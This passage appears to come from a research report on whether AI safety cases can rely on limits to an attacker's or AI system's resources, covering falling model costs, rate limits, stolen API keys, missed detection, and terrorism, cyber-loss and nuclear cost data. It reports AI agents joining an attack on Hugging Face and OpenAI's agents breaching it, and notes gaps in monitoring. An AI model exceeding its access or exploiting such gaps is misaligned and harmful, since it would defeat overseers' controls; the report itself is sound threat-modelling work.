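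Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated an even faster fall in a 2026 report. The cost of a fixed level of performance drops by 47% a quarter, or about thirteenfold a year, by their estimate, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives their example of doctoral-level science questions, which OpenAI's o3 model answered for $0.30 each in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched its performance for $0.0004 each.

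Zhu (2026) is much more cautious in *The Price of Intelligence*. Zhu's index tracks the list prices of hundreds of models, adjusted for quality. It fell by about 40% a year per token between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%, but did not fall at all in the last seven months. Zhu also withdrew an earlier finding about the price per completed task. One version of the new calculation shows that price falling by 38% a year and another shows it more than doubling, but the uncertainty is too wide for either result to mean much. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months.

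The table applies each rate for one year to the middle case.

| What stays the same | Change in a year | Cost a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, using the cheapest model (Emberson and Roodman) | 13 times cheaper | $30,000 |
| Performance, using the cheapest model (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5 to 10 times cheaper | $39,000 to $78,000 |
| Quality, at list prices per token (Zhu) | 40% cheaper | $235,000 |
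| Always using the best model (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3 to 18 times dearer | $1.2 million to $7 million |

The first two rows are the right kind of measure for R, because an attacker is free to switch to the cheapest model. But Emberson and Roodman accept that real users save less than this because they don't keep switching, and that developers may train models to do well on the tests. Answering an exam question is also very different from running an agent for a month. Gundlach and colleagues' closest test to agent work was a set of software repairs. They estimated that the price fell by a factor of 4.7 a year on that test, but they had data on so few models that it may even have risen. Prices for open-weight models, which matter most to an attacker who rents GPUs, fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on the other two tests.

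The last row applies only to a campaign that needs the newest model. When Anthropic compared its own models, making the Windows exploits required the newest one. But Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of a new level of performance falls by 66% in the first quarter after a model reaches it, and that the fall slows to 32% a quarter after two years. A campaign that cost $7 million because only one model could do it might cost $2.4 million three months later. A developer whose safety case relies on the price of compute would have to revise that case more than once a year.

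### Limits that remain when the price falls

AI companies set rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use in a given time. On the day he posted his bill, Steinberger's account made 206,000 requests, more than two a second. A new customer would probably not get that much capacity at once. Even METR needed unusually high limits from OpenAI to read the transcripts of the July attack quickly. An attacker could open many accounts, but each would have to get past the company's checks, and developers now apply know-your-customer rules to some models. Stealing an established customer's key avoids both problems, which may be why the METR key was worth so much.

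An open-weight model has no rate limit, but the attacker has to rent GPUs, and the cloud company may ask who is renting. Hardware supply should not stop a campaign that needs 33 to 120 GPUs. For 10,000 agents, the same calculation gives 3,300 to 12,000 GPUs, and an unknown customer would have trouble renting that many without a contract and a credit check. OpenAI also had to choose how to use its compute after July, when one of its engineers said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

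Detection would matter most if it were reliable, but in 2026 it often was not. METR missed the theft for three weeks because its researchers were used to large bills and frequent rate-limit errors, and at the time it had no way to set a spending cap on the key. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* gives that figure as a daily amount, so the $29,000 a day was about what four of OpenAI's heaviest users might spend. The Mexican developers' bill rose about 455-fold, which is much harder to overlook. Theft is therefore less likely to be noticed when the customer already uses a lot.

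OpenAI's technical report shows that it, too, missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its own agents reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some of the gaps are cheap to close. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and now monitors its keys for unusual use. Neither measure would catch an attacker who runs an open model on rented GPUs and pays the bill on time. Only the cloud company and the victims could notice that attacker.

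## Whether catastrophe needs a bigger budget than serious harm

Four men with less than £8,000 killed 52 people in London, so no developer can safely claim that serious harm takes a lot of money. A developer could make the narrower claim that a small budget may be enough to cause dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage, but that causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage takes far more money. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at this higher level, so a safety case written to that standard might still rest on a lack of resources.

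The September 2001 attacks seem to count against the claim that catastrophe needs a bigger budget than serious harm. They killed nearly 3,000 people, and even if a share of al-Qaeda's overheads brings their cost to $4 million or $5 million, that is only about half of what RAND allots to a standard operation by a leading state institution. But one attack could be an exception, so the claim needs to be tested against records of many attacks to see whether the worst ones had more resources.

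### How deaths are spread among attacks

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, analysed a database of terrorist attacks from 1968 to June 2006. It contained 9,101 attacks that killed somebody. The average death toll was 4.35, but the attack on New York in September 2001 killed 2,749. For attacks with 12 or more deaths, they found that the probability of a death toll x follows a power law:

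P(x) ∝ x^(−α), with α ≈ 2.38

In a power law, multiplying the size of an event by ten divides its frequency by the same number, whatever the event's size. Here the share of attacks that kill at least x people falls in proportion to x^(−1.38), so attacks ten times as deadly are about 24 times rarer. Such a distribution has a "heavy tail", meaning that extreme events are rare but far more common than in a bell-shaped distribution, such as that of people's heights. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if heights followed a power law with the same average, nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

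Only 6% of the deadly attacks killed 12 or more people, but by the fitted curve they caused roughly 60% of the deaths. The same curve gives about a one in four chance of an attack as deadly as the one on New York somewhere in the world during those 38 years. Clauset and colleagues conclude that severe attacks don't need a different kind of explanation from small ones, though they accept that organisers may prepare them differently. The curve doesn't have the break one might expect if catastrophes needed far larger budgets.

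### Whether bigger groups cause worse attacks

*The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) covers 910 groups that carried out attacks between 1968 and 2008. Groups attacked more often as they gained experience, with a median gap of 124 days after the first attack and 21 days after the 25th. Their attacks did not become deadlier. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 killed 5.1. Among 80 groups with membership estimates, there was no significant relationship between a group's size and the death toll of its deadliest attack, after adjusting for how often it attacked.

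In this account, a larger staff makes more attempts, each with the same small chance of becoming a catastrophe. On the fitted curve, about one deadly attack in 120 kills at least 50 people, and one in 19,000 kills at least 2,000. If each attack costs $10,000, the rough average for the European cells, the expected cost per success is $1.2 million for at least 50 deaths and $190 million for at least 2,000. Raising the death threshold 40-fold therefore raises the expected cost about 160-fold.

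The narrower claim may well be right about the expected cost of a catastrophe, but it is wrong about the smallest budget that matters. A group that can pay for one deadly attack still has a one in 19,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, which is about 500 times the annual limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues sketched.

These odds pool very different attacks, including knife attacks, which do not kill 2,000 people. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) reports that the power law holds for each type of weapon, with different exponents, but not for each region or tactic. Al-Qaeda spent about $500,000, not $190 million, because its planners chose a method that could kill thousands. The figures on group size are also rough, because experts placed each group in one of four brackets, such as 100 to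 1,000 members. These figures measure membership rather than money.

Better evidence on money comes from Pakistan, where the government takes a 2.5% religious levy from the bank accounts of Sunni Muslims just before Ramadan. It exempts deposits below a threshold tied to the price of silver. When silver is expensive, the threshold rises, so fewer people pay the levy and more give to charity instead. Some of those donations reach terrorist groups. *Terrorism Financing, Recruitment, and Attacks* (Limodio, 2022) compared Sunni-majority cities with others over 588 months. The Sunni-majority cities had more attacks and casualties when silver was expensive, but only around Ramadan. Bombings and heavily armed assaults increased, while stabbings and kidnappings did not. The effect was stronger where recruits were plentiful.

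Money therefore matters to violent groups, at least for attacks that need equipment. But the extra casualties may come from more attacks rather than deadlier ones, which would fit the results on group size. The effect is also modest. Another version of the paper, *Terrorism Financing, Recruitment and Attacks*, estimates that 10% more funding leads to about 2.5% more attacks, so doubling a group's funds would lead to about 19% more. The clearest evidence that resources make attacks deadlier comes from civil wars. Belgioioso's *Empirical Analysis* finds that support from outside non-state groups raises the death toll of rebels' terrorism.

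Clauset and Gleditsch thought terrorism could not be mass-produced because people have to plan each attack. They wrote that even cyberterrorism would probably not scale up without advances in general artificial intelligence. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so human labour may no longer limit the number of computer attacks, though bombings would still need people.

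### Losses from computer failures and attacks

Losses from computer incidents are even more uneven. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) covers 4,667 incidents between 2008 and 2020 with a known loss. The median loss was $108,000 and the mean was $16.8 million, about 160 times as much. About eight incidents (0.17%) cost more than $1 billion each. The costliest 0.5% together cost about as much as all the others.

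*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) finds that in most sectors the distribution of losses has such a heavy tail that the average loss is mathematically infinite. The recorded average therefore tends to keep rising as larger losses occur, so past losses are a poor guide to the worst case. Neither study measured what attackers spent, and some incidents, such as payment processing errors, had no attacker.

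Insurers have tried to estimate how often the largest losses will happen, but they use "catastrophe" for much smaller events than this report does. Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) sets the threshold at $800 million, which is closer to what this report calls a serious harm. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used insurance claims to identify more than 150 incidents between 2020 and 2024 that hit several organisations at once. They ranked these by number of victims, as a stand-in for losses, and estimated that an incident ten times as large is 5.5 times rarer. They estimate that a loss of about $200 billion would happen once every 206 years on average.

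The 206-year estimate could easily be wrong, since its standard deviation is 621 years. Two other curves fitted the data slightly better than the power law, though not significantly, and huge losses are rarer under both. Henderson and colleagues think even the $200 billion estimate may be too pessimistic, because potential victims react to an attack. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies that had not yet been hit switched off their computers.

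The two power laws have different implications for an attacker who makes n similar attempts. The largest result grows roughly as

n^(1/(α−1))

For terrorist attacks, α − 1 is 1.38, so doubling the number of attempts makes the deadliest one about 1.65 times as deadly. For cyber incidents it is 0.74, and doubling the attempts makes the largest about 2.5 times as large. If attacks resembled random draws from these records, spending more on cyberattacks would increase the worst damage more than proportionally. That is doubtful, because the cyber records include accidents and an attacker can choose a target.

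States have the largest budgets, but they do not seem to have caused most of the damage from major cyber events. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) compiles losses from 24 such events since 1998, and The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* puts the total at $326.4 billion. The title of a related article by Johansmeyer, in *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, gives the states' share as $40 billion, or about an eighth. This is weak evidence about what a large budget could do, because states may not want indiscriminate damage.

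### What a nuclear weapon cost

The price of nuclear weapons is the best evidence that catastrophe takes more money than serious harm. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the American programme cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, or $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. It had produced four devices by August 1945, at an average of $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. *20 Little-Known Facts About the $2 Billion Manhattan Project* (Malone, 2025) puts the programme's peak workforce at over 129,000.

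About 84% of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4%. An attacker who already had the material would therefore avoid most of the cost, but money may not be enough to obtain it. Aum Shinrikyo had a billion dollars in assets and did not find a seller.

The Manhattan Project's total cost overstates what an imitator would need. The United States was in a hurry and did not know which method would work, so it paid for three ways of enriching uranium as well as for plutonium. An imitator could choose one method. But the plutonium plant at Hanford alone cost $4.5 billion in 1996 dollars, and a half-finished plant would not have produced a bomb.

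Long-term spending is a worse guide to what a single catastrophe would cost. Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* gives a total of $5.8 trillion, but most of that paid for an arsenal and delivery systems far larger than one catastrophe requires.

### Campaigns that have to keep going

Attackers could also cause a catastrophe by repeating a smaller crime many times. By the earlier estimates, causing a billion dollars of losses through ransomware takes $29 million to $117 million, or $8 million to $11 million if AI does most of the labour. If costs rose in proportion, causing $200 billion of losses would take $5.8 billion to $23 billion, or $1.6 billion to $2.2 billion with AI. It would also take nearly 200,000 people, or 20,000 to 40,000 with AI.

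Costs would probably rise faster than this, because firms would repair their systems, police would prioritise the gangs, and the most profitable victims would already have paid. But ransoms would cover much of the running cost, so a developer could more easily defend the claim that no system could recruit tens of thousands of criminals unnoticed than the claim that no system could finance them.

### Damage that spreads without further spending

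Some damage grows without further spending by the attacker. The costliest cyber events in Johansmeyer's data are two self-spreading programs, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004. They caused losses of $65.2 billion and $66.6 billion respectively, according to an article in The Loop, a political science blog. Nobody seems to know what their creators spent.

Johansmeyer calls his estimates the best of a bad situation, since they draw on old public figures that others had often recycled. About 93% of the losses in an earlier version of his data fell between 1998 and 2008. Defences have improved since then, so a copy of MyDoom would do far less damage today. Neither program caused $100 billion in losses even at its peak, so no cyber event in the data was a catastrophe in this report's sense. A self-spreading program could still come closer to catastrophe than any recorded campaign of separate break-ins,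 and for much less money.

A contagious disease would also spread at no further expense to its makers, who would pay only for the laboratory and the first release. Novices in the laboratory trial failed for lack of skill, so a budget limit would do little to stop a system or a group that had the skill.

Damage can also spread through a shared supplier. CDK Global, which sells software to American car dealers, paid a $25 million ransom after a 2024 attack that cost its industry about $1 billion, according to *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025). By breaking into one company, the attackers stopped work at many others. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* cites research which found that the vulnerability of the American system for large payments between banks similarly lies mostly in a handful of institutions. It also describes a "cyber run", in which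 an attack destroys confidence and customers withdraw their money, as in a bank run. The withdrawals would add to the damage at no extra cost to the attacker.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers around the world. No attacker was involved. Gorelick (2024) reports that the crash grounded planes, closed businesses and stopped markets.

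The most widely quoted estimate of the loss from the CrowdStrike outage is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). It covers only direct losses to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that one in four of these companies were disrupted and lost an average of $43.6 million each, which is consistent with the total (125 × $43.6 million = $5.45 billion). Healthcare companies lost the most, $1.94 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

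Henderson and colleagues, using Johansmeyer's data, give only $1.7 billion. This is hard to reconcile with Parametrix's figure, because a total for everyone should be higher than a total for 500 companies. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, which gives it a reason to prefer a high figure, but its method is more explicit. By either estimate, a mistake that required no budget did serious harm but was not close to a catastrophe.

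A deliberate attack might cause larger losses than the CrowdStrike outage, although Parametrix's chief executive told Cyber Daily that the outage shows the extent of such a loss "but also its boundaries". CrowdStrike wanted to repair the damage, and its update did not destroy customers' data. An attacker with the same access could choose the worst moment, erase files and obstruct the repairs. But CrowdStrike had spent years winning the access that made the outage so large, and an attacker would have to steal it. That might cost roughly as much as the final phase of the SolarWinds espionage operation, about $6.6 million by the earlier estimate.

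### How damage grows with spending

The table sorts the routes to catastrophe by how quickly damage grows as an attacker spends more. The answers are judgements based on the cases above.

| Route | How damage grows with spending | Could a lack of money rule out a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate frauds or ransomware attacks | In proportion, then more slowly as victims and recruits run out | Partly, though a shortage of staff is the better argument |
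| Many bombings or shootings | More slowly: ten times the deaths takes about 24 times as many attacks | No, because one well-chosen plan was enough in 2001 |
| Building a nuclear weapon from nothing | Not at all below billions of dollars, then very fast | Yes, unless the attacker can buy or steal the material |
| Self-spreading software | Faster, since victims' machines do the work | No, skill and defences set the limit |
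| Attack through a shared supplier | In a jump, once the attacker has access | No, access sets the limit |
| Contagious disease | Faster, since infection does the work | No, skill sets the limit |

A resource limit could therefore give a safety case some support if the developer applied it to particular routes to harm. For instance, proof that a system would never gather more than $10 million would be good evidence that it could not enrich its own uranium. The same proof would be little evidence of whether the system could write a self-spreading program, so the developer would need separate evidence about the system's skill, its access and the state of defences.
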